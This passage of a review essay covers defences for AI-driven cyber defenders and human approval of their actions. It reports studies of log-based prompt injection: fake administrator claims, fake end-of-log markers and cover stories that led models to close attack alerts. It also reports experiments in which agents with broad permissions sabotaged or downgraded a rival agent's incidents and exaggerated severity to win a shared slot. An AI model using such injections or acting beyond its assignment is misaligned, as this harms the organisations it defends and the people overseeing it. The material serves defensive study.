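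The design seems to have two other weaknesses, which the paper doesn't test. The water balance doesn't cover acidity, yet all five of RL-MTD's violations concerned pH. If an attacker falsified the pH readings and the twin learned from them, the twin and the sensors would agree and the volumes would still add up. An attacker could also poison the twin gradually over several weeks. The gap between the twin and the sensors would then widen slowly, which the shield treats as wear.

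An attacker might also exploit the fallback of keeping the addresses unchanged. This is safe for the pumps, but in the test without address changes, the attacker found all seven machines in about 12 seconds. Someone who could repeatedly make the twin fail its check, or hold a tank near its alarm limit, could stop the addresses from changing. The result would resemble the backdoored CAGE 2 defender that does nothing. BALLAST alerts an operator when the twin fails its check, and the rule that blocks scanners would keep running. But an ordinary rejection raises no alert, so a long series of them could go unnoticed.

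The shield's estimate of the installation time may also be wrong. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues used software switches, but they cite a study of six commercial switches in which three confirmed new rules before the rules took effect. The delay reached 400 milliseconds on one and occasionally 22 seconds on another. On such switches, a change could pass the 50-millisecond test and still disrupt commands. The team expects its first results from industrial hardware in early 2027.

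In the proposed rollout at a new plant, BALLAST would only observe for the first 14 days while the twin learns, much like the audit mode in Microsoft's Defender. For the next 14 days, it would change addresses at no more than half the usual maximum rate and with twice the usual guard band. Any violation would return the network to fixed addresses and alert an operator.

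## Language-model security agents with wider permissions than their assignment

BALLAST's agent can only propose a time to change a plant's network addresses and a way to shuffle them, so a shield can check every proposal against a few fixed rules. A defender built on a large language model is much harder to check this way because it reads about an incident in ordinary text, plans several steps and carries them out with general tools.

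Unlike the CAGE 2 defender, a language-model agent with a command-line tool has no fixed list of actions. It reads log lines that an attacker may have written, and it holds credentials that often give it more access than its current task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) mentions an agent that sorted bug reports for the Cline project and used the same credentials as the system that publishes Cline's software. An attacker took over the agent through text it read, and an unauthorised release followed, affecting a tool with millions of users.

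Researchers have paid more attention to what language-model agents read than to what they do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on the security of these agents. About 66% of the papers concern how agents take in information, and only four (4.7%) concern tool misuse and other weaknesses in how they act.

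### Instructions and cover stories in the logs

Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It takes little effort against a security agent because servers log whatever visitors send them. The same weakness affected Fail2ban. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends that designers assume an attacker can write part of the log, and warns that injected text could lead an agent to use tools outside its investigation.

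In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted such text in malicious log entries and gave them to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Each test had 120 malicious entries. A plain order to ignore previous instructions never made the model label an attack as benign, but a false claim to be the security administrator did so in 68% of cases. When the model had to summarise an entry, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a harmless verdict spoiled 96% of the summaries. When it had to recommend a response, up to 39% of the attacks led it to advise doing nothing.

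Marking every field as untrusted data cut the 68% to 15%. Even with the best of the four set-ups, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average across all tasks. The model could only give advice, so these are examples of induced inaction.

Newer models resist crude instructions better. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company in which a model decides whether to close an alert or send it to an analyst. A fixed instruction planted in the logs never caused Google's Gemini 4 to close an attack alert. But an attacker who could see the verdict and try again did better with cover stories, such as a claim that the company's own engineers had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix. With these, Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attack alerts it would otherwise have passed on, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 56% within eight attempts.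 Warning the model to treat log fields as data doesn't help much here, because a false explanation can mislead the model even when it treats it as data.

A filter in front of the model can catch many injections, but it adds delay. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that an off-the-shelf filter caught 94.5% of 200 manipulated inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. All 200 inputs came from general collections of jailbreak prompts, some of them disguised, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter would catch a plausible cover story.

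Canale also limited what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent severe and high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In the first three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. It missed four attacks in three new periods. Tighter permissions normally do not help against induced inaction, but when an agent's job includes closing alerts, the owner can restrict that action.

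### Two agents and one incident queue

Kanchi's experiments test whether an agent keeps to its assignment when its permissions are wider than the assignment. They involve no attacker and no injected text. In a simulated security operations centre, two agents running the same model work as analysts, each with one incident assigned to it in a written record. Both have the role of incident coordinator, which lets them raise or lower the severity of any incident in the queue, move it out of the queue or redirect resources. An agent must hold an escalation slot to resolve an incident before its deadline. The slot goes to the incident with the highest severity, even if the other agent already holds it.

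Kanchi counts an action as a violation if

permitted ∧ ¬(within the assignment) ∧ changed the other agent's state

If the platform permits agent A to lower the severity of an incident recorded as agent B's, and A does so, A has committed a violation. Reading B's incident would not count, because it changes nothing, nor would raising the severity of an incident that A owns.

The reward gives the agents a reason to interfere. In the fully competitive version, an agent earns

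R = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) ÷ 2

An agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 earns nothing. If it ruins the other agent's work, both score 0 and it earns 50.

Kanchi varied one paragraph of the instructions and kept the tools and permissions the same. The paragraph either omitted the actions the agent could take on the other agent's incident, listed them, or listed them and stated their effect. The table shows how many of ten runs contained a violation.

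| Model | Actions not listed | Actions listed | Listed with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 1 | At least 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kanchi writes that no model committed a violation when the actions were unlisted, but the published table shows one GLM-5 run that did. With only ten runs, zero violations is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. GPT-6 Astra returned no text on most calls, so Kanchi doesn't treat its zeros as evidence of restraint. Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

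A larger experiment supports the main pattern. Two agents share a limited pool of machines while each prepares a software release, and either can cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi ran every combination of conditions 52 times for three of the models. When the paragraph did not list the action, there were no violations in 624 runs, although the tool for it was always available. The table shows the runs in which the paragraph listed it.

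| Reward and paragraph | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

An owner could therefore prevent many violations by rewarding each agent only for its own work and leaving other agents' incidents out of its list of options. But the agent would still have the permission. An attacker who can write to the logs might describe the missing option and its benefit there, which could have the same effect as the paragraph, though Kanchi didn't test this.

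A fixed program applies the three-part test to the logs, so anyone can repeat the count, but the program can't distinguish an agent that sabotages its rival from one that misreads the assignment record or helps with a neglected incident. Other evidence suggests that competition was the motive. In the incident queue, 43 of 44 violations came from an agent that was waiting for the slot. In the release experiments, the agents mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in 88% of violations, though a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. When the two newer Claude models explained their refusals, they mostly cited the harm or unfairness to the other agent, and much less often the limits of their assignment.

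Kanchi then changed the queue to let both agents finish with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable. There were three versions. The first had no enforcement. In the second, a fixed rule blocked any action on an incident that the record assigned to the other agent. In the third, a smaller model judged each action before it happened. Each table cell gives the number of runs, out of 40, with a violation, followed by the number in which the other agent missed its deadline.

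| Enforcement | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, then 0 | 27, then 15 | 24, then 14 |
| Fixed rule | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Model as judge | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |

The fixed rule was certain to reduce violations to zero because it blocks exactly the actions the test counts as violations. The deadline results are better evidence that the rule helps. Both agents finished on time in all 40 runs for every model when the rule was in place, but without it both did so in only 16 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek.

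Neither the rule nor the judge stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its incident to take the slot. This exaggeration caused the only missed deadline under the judge. The queue would need a separate source for the correct severity to prevent it.

### OWASP's countermeasures for an agent that quarantines laptops

OWASP lists measures against excessive agency in language-model applications. These could apply, for example, to an agent that investigates alerts and is allowed to quarantine staff laptops, which cuts them off from the network.

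| Measure | Example for the laptop agent | Effect, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | It can read alerts and quarantine laptops, but has no email or command-line tool | Prevents excessive agency |
| Narrower functions | The quarantine tool accepts one laptop's identifier and can't wipe the disk | Prevents excessive agency |
| Least privilege | The agent's account has no rights over servers | Prevents excessive agency |
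| Authorisation in the downstream system | The device-management system checks every request against its own rules | Prevents excessive agency |
| Human approval | An analyst confirms the quarantine of a laptop that runs an essential service | Prevents excessive agency |
| Rate limit | The agent can quarantine at most five laptops an hour | Only limits damage |
| Logging and monitoring | Staff can see each quarantine and reverse it | Only limits damage |

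Even with these measures, the agent can quarantine the wrong laptop. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took 16 actions a day, two of which targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. Human review of every alert contained more attacks (32 instead of 17) but took a median of 28.7 minutes instead of 8.9. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent acts alone only if the action is reversible, and attaches a script for undoing it. The agent could then quarantine a laptop on its own, but would need a person's authorisation to wipe one.

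Koutidis and colleagues built an agent with narrow functions. Its model chooses one of six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies a target. Another program checks the target's format and builds the command from a template, so the model never writes commands. In a test with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. Four were proposals to block an address when the researchers expected the agent to disable a user, and one was a proposal to stop a process with the wrong target.

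According to Koutidis and colleagues, the format check would have rejected that target. All 41 actions in the test were held for human approval and none took effect, so this protection wasn't fully tested. A format check also can't catch a correctly formatted mistake, such as the identifier of a healthy laptop.

The best evidence for least privilege and downstream authorisation comes from work outside security. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and included malicious instructions in the text the models read. After a model had chosen a request, Hagverdiyev sent the same request to the service with different credentials, so any difference in the outcome came from the credentials rather than a new choice by the model.

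The models chose 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad credential, the service carried out 1,649 of them, or 8.9% to 37.8% of each model's valid decisions. With credentials limited to the task's actions and resources, it carried out none and refused no permitted request. The models were just as easy to fool in both cases. The absence of out-of-task actions follows from how the service checks requests, as with Kanchi's fixed rule, and depends on limits that Hagverdiyev wrote for each task in advance.

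### When the agent lacks a permission it needs

Attackers change their methods, so an owner can't predict every action a defender will need. If the laptop agent finds an intruder on a server, it can't isolate that server. Canale's system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other types. That result concerns detection, but a list of permissions based on past incidents could go out of date in the same way. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patching a machine or reversing a configuration change would need a longer list of actions or human approval.

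One response is to determine permissions separately for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task requires. The model's predictions, combined with a fixed limit for each department, removed 84.4% of the permissions, weighted by risk, that an agent with full access would have had. The department limits alone removed 27.9%.

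But 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes those wrongly removed permissions, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. No setting met both conditions. The tasks were written for an invented company with six departments, and the permissions needed during an attack would probably be harder to predict.

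Temporary permissions are one way to correct such mistakes without giving the agent broad access all the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes just-in-time provisioning, in which a system grants authority only when a specific action requires it. For example, after a confirmed incident on a server, the laptop agent could receive a 30-minute permission to isolate only that server.

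Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a more detailed scheme. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others, within limits the owner has set, until they expire. Borrowing uses up a budget. The cost depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of properties. If φ is the share of that combination it already has, the cost is multiplied by

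s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

One combination the system forbids is an agent that can read untrusted text, access sensitive data, and either communicate externally or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of these abilities and 3 for an agent with two.

A security agent can easily need all three. The laptop agent reads logs that attackers may have written, those logs may contain confidential data, and a quarantine changes something. Under this rule, the system would refuse the quarantine. Giving up access to the logs first wouldn't help, because the properties stay with the agent until its session ends and its memory of the task is cleared. The owner would have to keep confidential data out of the logs, or leave the quarantine to a person or a separate program. Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a concept and say its practical value is an open question.

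Temporary permissions also need to be checked when an action takes effect. An agent may read an approval and prepare a command, then send it after someone has withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed.

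In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models usually went ahead with an unauthorised action if nobody told them about the change. In one set of coding tasks, a service that didn't recheck approvals accepted all 12 attempts to publish to a production system after approval had been withdrawn, while a service that rechecked them accepted none. The check added less than a millisecond on average. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test system for which they still had permission, as their instructions allowed. A refusal therefore doesn't have to leave an agent stuck if its owner has named a permitted alternative, such as alerting an analyst when it can't isolate a server.

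These results partly support the answer to the objection. Services can enforce narrow permissions and withdraw them on time, but predicting the right permissions is still unreliable. Kanchi's test of a fixed rule comes closest to per-incident permissions for a defender, and both agents could finish their work under that rule. The rule checks the current assignment record instead of changing each agent's account, so it avoids the need to adjust permissions for every task, which Kanchi doubts organisations can do. But the assignments stayed the same throughout a run, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could obtain a new permission quickly enough during an attack.

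Attackers can also manipulate the decision to grant a permission. Noyan warns that a classifier will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. If a forged alert is enough to open an incident, an intruder could give the laptop agent authority over a healthy server and then provoke the agent into isolating it. The owner could require evidence from a second source before granting any permission, and exclude the most important servers from automatic grants.

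## Proposals for human approval of defensive actions

An owner who doesn't let the defender act automatically on the most important servers still has to decide how to isolate them during an attack. Requiring a person to approve each action first reduces the defender's mistakes but gives the intruder more time. A person could instead review each action after the defender takes it, which avoids that delay but may cause users a needless outage.

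### What each proposal would let a defender do alone

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) describes the most independent defender. CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and CSET at Georgetown University in the United States published the work jointly. CSET states that the two editions have the same content, so they count as one proposal. The work draws on literature reviews and interviews with 23 experts.

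The long-term goal is a defender that makes high-stakes decisions without prior approval, within authorised bounds. People would design, test and audit it but would not assign its tasks. The main reason is that a defender loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers just before the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours, yet it was still disabling computers at least a month later. This example shows that detection alone isn't enough, but a delay of a month probably had causes other than slow approval.

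Most of the people consulted thought that partial autonomy would have to come before full autonomy. For that stage, CSET's edition suggests setting a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action, based on the action's complexity and the harm an error would do. Its examples of risky actions are temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer. It notes that even human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act. It leaves policymakers to set the thresholds and decide whether some actions should always need a person's authorisation.

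It also suggests that the thresholds could vary with the threat, like the US military's DEFCON alert levels. This makes sense if raising the level requires reliable intelligence. If a burst of alerts were enough to give the defender more freedom, an attacker could forge one and then cause the defender to isolate healthy machines.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper in the Balsillie Papers series, uses an electricity grid as its example. The owner would write down an "autonomy envelope", which lists what the defender may do without approval, for how long, and what it does if its sensors fail. The defender could isolate part of the computer network and reroute, slow or filter traffic on its own. It would need a person's authorisation to operate power switches or change protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty power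 equipment.

The defender would have to call a person, or switch to a safe mode with fewer powers, whenever

t > T or confidence < τ_C or risk > τ_R or externality > τ_X

Here t is presumably the time the defender has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on other operators. The other symbols are limits that the owner and regulators would set.

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that a defender may need to isolate a compromised grid substation within milliseconds, but authorisation takes minutes or longer. They support this with a stylised scenario and no measurements. The example also fits poorly with their envelope, which would require authorisation if the defender had to open power switches to isolate the substation.

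Their lists also contain a contradiction, because deception, such as the use of decoys, appears both among the permitted actions and among the reasons to call a person. Restricting a defender to network actions doesn't keep it from disturbing physical equipment. In the BALLAST tests, changing network addresses alone took the simulated water plant outside its safe range.

*An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* argues for closer human control in a hospital setting, where blocking traffic to stop an attack can also interrupt a medical service. It recommends that an agent analyse the network and suggest firewall changes, while staff keep the authority to approve, modify or override high-impact ones.

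The researchers' agent can block or allow a network address or a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic), or do nothing. Another program carries out its choice without operator approval, which the researchers leave for future work. The agent's reward depends only on failed remote logins at two machines, so it includes no penalty for blocking legitimate traffic. Administrators use those machines to manage the hospital's computers from outside. An agent could earn the full reward by blocking all remote logins to them, which might also lock out the people who would need to undo the block. Allowing traffic needs oversight too, since a mistake could open the firewall to an intruder.

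| Proposal | What the defender may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and colleagues, long-term goal | High-stakes actions within authorised bounds | Not specified |
| Lohn and colleagues, first stage | Depends on the action's complexity and the harm an error would do | Thresholds still undecided |
| Yazdinejad and colleagues | Isolate part of the network; reroute, slow or filter traffic | Changes to relays, safety logic or power switches; actions that affect other operators |
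| Hospital agent, as recommended | Analyse attacks and suggest firewall changes | High-impact changes |
| Hospital agent, as built | Block or allow addresses and ports | Nothing |

Under all the proposals, the defender's freedom to act depends on the harm an action could cause. They differ mainly in whether they treat delay or disruption as the greater danger, and none measures both for the same system.

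### Current law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, so an owner would first have to find out whether a particular defender qualifies. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

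The rules do not apply yet. According to *Article 14*, another online edition of the Act, they start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, level of autonomy and context. A defender with a human on the loop could therefore comply in principle, if the person can stop it and reverse its actions. If an action is irreversible, the person can only override it beforehand.

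The requirement for a safe halt is difficult to apply to a defender. Stopping one in the middle of an attack might leave healthy machines isolated if its isolations stay in force, or reconnect an intruder if they are lifted. The owner has to decide before an incident what will happen to existing isolations when the defender is stopped.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for this problem unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since an analyst who knows about automation bias can still approve a false alert at the end of a long shift.

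The most relevant official advice for industrial plants is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, released the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. They also call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

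This advice is closer to the hospital paper's recommendation than to the long-term goal of Lohn and colleagues. But the agencies also recognise that people are a weak safeguard if the system overloads them. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they see and hear. An operator who made such a check could have caught the falsified tank levels in the DHALSIM water system.

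A second guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), mainly concerns agents built on language models. Six agencies wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guide advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of the isolation decisions a defender is built to make. For agents with more responsibility, it recommends increasing autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

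The guide suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Several agents add little protection if they all read the same forged log. The guide also recommends that agents stop and call a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. Though sensible for an agent that processes invoices, this default is risky for a defender, because an intruder who can create uncertainty can make the defender stop.

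### When approval is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows how the right choice depends on the action and the alerts. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the extra loss from waiting for approval when the alert is real, and C the loss from isolating a system because of a false alert. Suppose for now that the approver never makes a mistake.

Asking then costs pL per alert on average, because the delay matters only when the attack is real. Acting alone costs (1 − p)C, because the isolation is wrong only when the alert is false. Acting alone is better when

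pL > (1 − p)C

The numbers below are invented, and the units could be thousands of pounds or hours of lost work.

| p | L | C | Cost of asking | Cost of acting alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | Act alone |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 14 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Ask |

The first two rows could describe a staff laptop and a payment server. The alert is equally credible in both, yet the defender should isolate the laptop at once and ask about the server. Rearranging the formula gives the chance above which acting alone is better:

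p > C ÷ (L + C)

That is about 17% for the laptop and 67% for the server. A single confidence limit for every action, such as a fixed τ_C in the rule from Yazdinejad and colleagues, would therefore be too strict for laptops or too lax for servers. Their separate risk limit helps, but an owner would still do better to set a confidence limit for each type of action.

In the third row, an attacker has added forged alerts. Suppose 100 alerts about laptops originally included 30 real ones. To bring p down from 0.3 to 0.1, the attacker has to forge another 200, so that 30 out of 300 are real. If the defender acts alone on all 300, it wrongly isolates 270 laptops at a total cost of 540. Asking about all of them would cost 300, but a defender that still assumes p = 0.3 will continue to act alone.

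One remedy is to estimate p from recent cases that people have checked. With L = 10 and C = 2, the owner could withdraw the defender's permission to isolate laptops when fewer than one in six of its recent isolations were justified. The estimate would lag behind a sudden flood of forged alerts, so the owner would also need to cap isolations per hour.

The forged alerts also lengthen the queue for approval. If each check takes five minutes, one analyst needs just over 8 hours for 100 requests and 25 hours for 300. Real requests wait behind forged ones, so L rises. In the third row, acting alone becomes better again once L exceeds 18. An attacker who can forge enough alerts can therefore cause needless isolations if the defender acts alone, or late approvals if it has to wait for an analyst.

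An owner can also reduce L. CSET's edition of the joint report suggests slowing the network during an attack, or switching to manual operation, to give people time to respond. It adds that attackers aren't always fast, since copying large files takes time and some intruders move slowly to avoid detection. If slowing the traffic from a suspect server halved L from 10 to 5, the threshold for isolating it without approval would rise from 67% to 80%. The slowdown would also do some harm, but probably much less than a full outage.

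### When the approver makes mistakes

People who approve actions sometimes approve the wrong ones. Let e be the share of false alerts that the approver wrongly accepts. Asking now costs pL + (1 − p)eC on average, so it is better than acting alone only when

pL < (1 − p)(1 − e)C

In the laptop example with forged alerts, this means 1 < 1.8(1 − e), so e must be below about 44%. The limit for the payment server is about 79%. Approval for minor actions is worthwhile only if the approver is fairly reliable, but even a careless approver is useful when a wrong isolation would do a lot of damage.

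Forged alerts are harder to recognise than ordinary false alarms, especially if the approver sees the same data as the defender. Of the 270 false alerts about laptops, 200 are forged. Suppose the approver rejects all 70 ordinary ones but accepts 60% of the forged ones. The approver would then wrongly accept 120 alerts, or 44% of the false ones, which is enough to cancel the benefit of asking for approval. An approver who performs well in normal times may therefore be no help against an attacker who forges alerts.

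The approver may also reject a real alert, which lets the attack continue for longer than the usual delay. Suppose rejecting a real alert leads to a loss of 100, L is still 10, and the approver never accepts a false alert. With p = 0.1 and C = 2, asking for approval is better than acting alone only if the approver rejects fewer than about 9% of real alerts. After 200 forged alerts, an analyst might well become too suspicious to stay below that limit.

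In Canale's simulation, human review took about three times as long as automatic containment but contained nearly twice as many attacks. The delay, typically almost half an hour, is longer than an episode in Du and Kiekintveld's test network. The formula includes the delay but not the extra attacks contained, because it assumes that the defender would act on every alert. An analyst may also find attacks that the automatic system would have ignored.

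*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites earlier findings that security tools can produce many false alarms, that analysts spend considerable effort checking them, and that fatigue affects analysts' decisions. The paper also plans an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners to test whether adapting the software's trust signals to the decision helps people judge alerts. It leaves the experiment to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics review. The experiment therefore can't yet provide a value for e, and results from students might not apply to experienced analysts.

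Alert screening is one way to reduce the load. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes it as filtering, prioritising, connecting and adding context to alerts before analysts deal with them. This could lower e by letting analysts give each request more attention. But a screening program can also hide real attacks. In Canale's tests, cover stories in the logs led Gemini 4 to close some attack alerts. An analyst would never have seen those alerts, so their skill at judging requests would not have helped.

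Analysts may approve requests without checking them, especially when the defender is usually right. If 95 of the last 100 requests were justified, an analyst can save time by accepting the next one unchecked and will seldom regret it. An intruder can exploit that habit by provoking the defender into requesting a harmful action. Requiring approval only for high-impact actions should help, because analysts would receive fewer requests and have more reason to check each one carefully.

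A company can measure e among its own staff by mixing test requests with real ones. Suppose it plants 20 requests based on false alerts, makes sure that approving them has no effect, and finds that analysts approve four. If the true error rate were 44%, four or fewer wrong approvals would occur only about 2% of the time, so the company could be fairly confident that approval is worthwhile in the laptop example. Five wrong approvals would be weaker evidence, since five or fewer would occur about 7% of the time. The tests should include well-made forgeries and requests during busy periods, because an average taken on quiet days would be misleading. Test requests also add to analysts' workload, which limits how many the company can plant.

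### Acting first and reversing the action later

A human on the loop avoids the delay by reviewing actions after the defender has taken them. This works best when a quick reversal removes most of the harm. Suppose the defender wrongly isolates a payment server, at a cost of 6 per hour. If nobody intervenes, the isolation lasts 3 hours and 20 minutes, which gives the earlier cost of 20. If an analyst reverses it after half an hour, the cost is 3.

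With p = 0.3 and L = 10, acting first and then reversing every wrong isolation has an expected loss of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per alert, compared with 3 for asking first and 14 for acting without review. A server that seemed to need prior approval may therefore not need it if someone reviews each isolation quickly. With these numbers, acting first is better than asking first as long as the average reversal takes less than about 43 minutes.

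The same analyst could make mistakes in either role. If the system acts first and the analyst overlooks a share e of the wrong isolations, leaving those servers disconnected for the full time, the loss is 2.1 + 11.9e. If the system asks first and the analyst wrongly approves the same share, the loss is 3 + 14e. At e = 20%, the loss is about 4.5 for acting first and 5.8 for asking, so the reversible action still has the lower loss.

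In practice the error rates may differ. After a wrong isolation, users complain that the server is down, which gives the analyst new evidence. But the analyst may assume that an action already in force had a good reason, or could reverse a correct isolation and let the intruder back in. An owner would need test requests that cover both kinds of review to compare them for a particular team.

The advantage also depends on having someone available. If nobody reviews the isolations until morning, a wrong one can last all night. Prior approval does not solve this, since a request sent at 3 a.m. would also go unanswered. Under the time limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, each isolation would end unless a person renewed it. This would help with wrong isolations, but it would also reconnect a real intruder who waited long enough. An owner might therefore let the isolation of a payment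 server expire but keep a laptop disconnected until someone examines it.

The main objection is that some actions have permanent effects. Wiping a user's computer, an example from Lohn and colleagues, clearly does if the computer holds the only copy of some files. The quick review does not reduce the harm from an irreversible action, so C stays at 20. The loss per alert is then 14 for acting first and 3 + 14e for asking, so asking is better for any e below about 79%.

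An undo command may restore the machine without repairing the consequences of the action, so checking that the system has one isn't enough. The entries below are examples of how an owner might classify actions.

| Action | What someone can restore | What may be lost for good | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic from one address | Normal speed | Some delayed work | Act, with a time limit |
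| Isolate a staff laptop | Its connection | A few hours of work | Act, then review |
| Isolate a payment server | Its connection | Sales during the outage | Act only if staff can review quickly |
| Isolate a hospital records server | Its connection | Timely treatment, if staff have no other access | Ask first, or provide a tested backup |
| Wipe a computer | Software and backed-up files | Files without a backup, evidence of the attack | Ask first |
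| Open a valve | The valve's position | Spilled water | Allow only in safe states of the plant |

Staff may also lose the ability to reverse an action during the incident. If the hospital agent blocks remote logins, for instance, an administrator may have to travel to the building to remove the block. A defender should be unable to cut off the account, connection or machine that staff need to undo its actions. This protected access would also be valuable to an intruder, so the owner should monitor it separately. The lockouts caused by Microsoft's false alerts were easier to reverse because administrators could still mark users as safe.

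Waiting for approval can have permanent effects too. An owner can reconnect a server that was isolated by mistake but can't take back data that an intruder has already copied, and files destroyed by malware such as HermeticWiper may be unrecoverable without a backup. A rule that allows only reversible actions without approval therefore doesn't by itself prevent irreversible harm. It works well when a reversible action is enough to stop that harm temporarily.

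The rule works well when an intruder is suspected on a laptop, because the defender can isolate the laptop at once while a person decides whether to wipe it. While the laptop is offline, the intruder can't use it to copy data or attack other machines, so waiting an hour for permission to wipe it does little harm. The analyst can also examine the disk, which an immediate wipe would have erased. Isolation doesn't protect files that malware is already destroying on that laptop, since the malware can keep running without a connection.

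In some plants, such as Huang and Zhu's reservoir, neither waiting nor acting can be safely undone. If the decision can't wait for an operator, the defender needs limits that engineers set in advance. Yazdinejad and colleagues' ban on automatic changes to protection relays is one such limit, as it means the relays can keep disconnecting faulty equipment whatever the defender decides.
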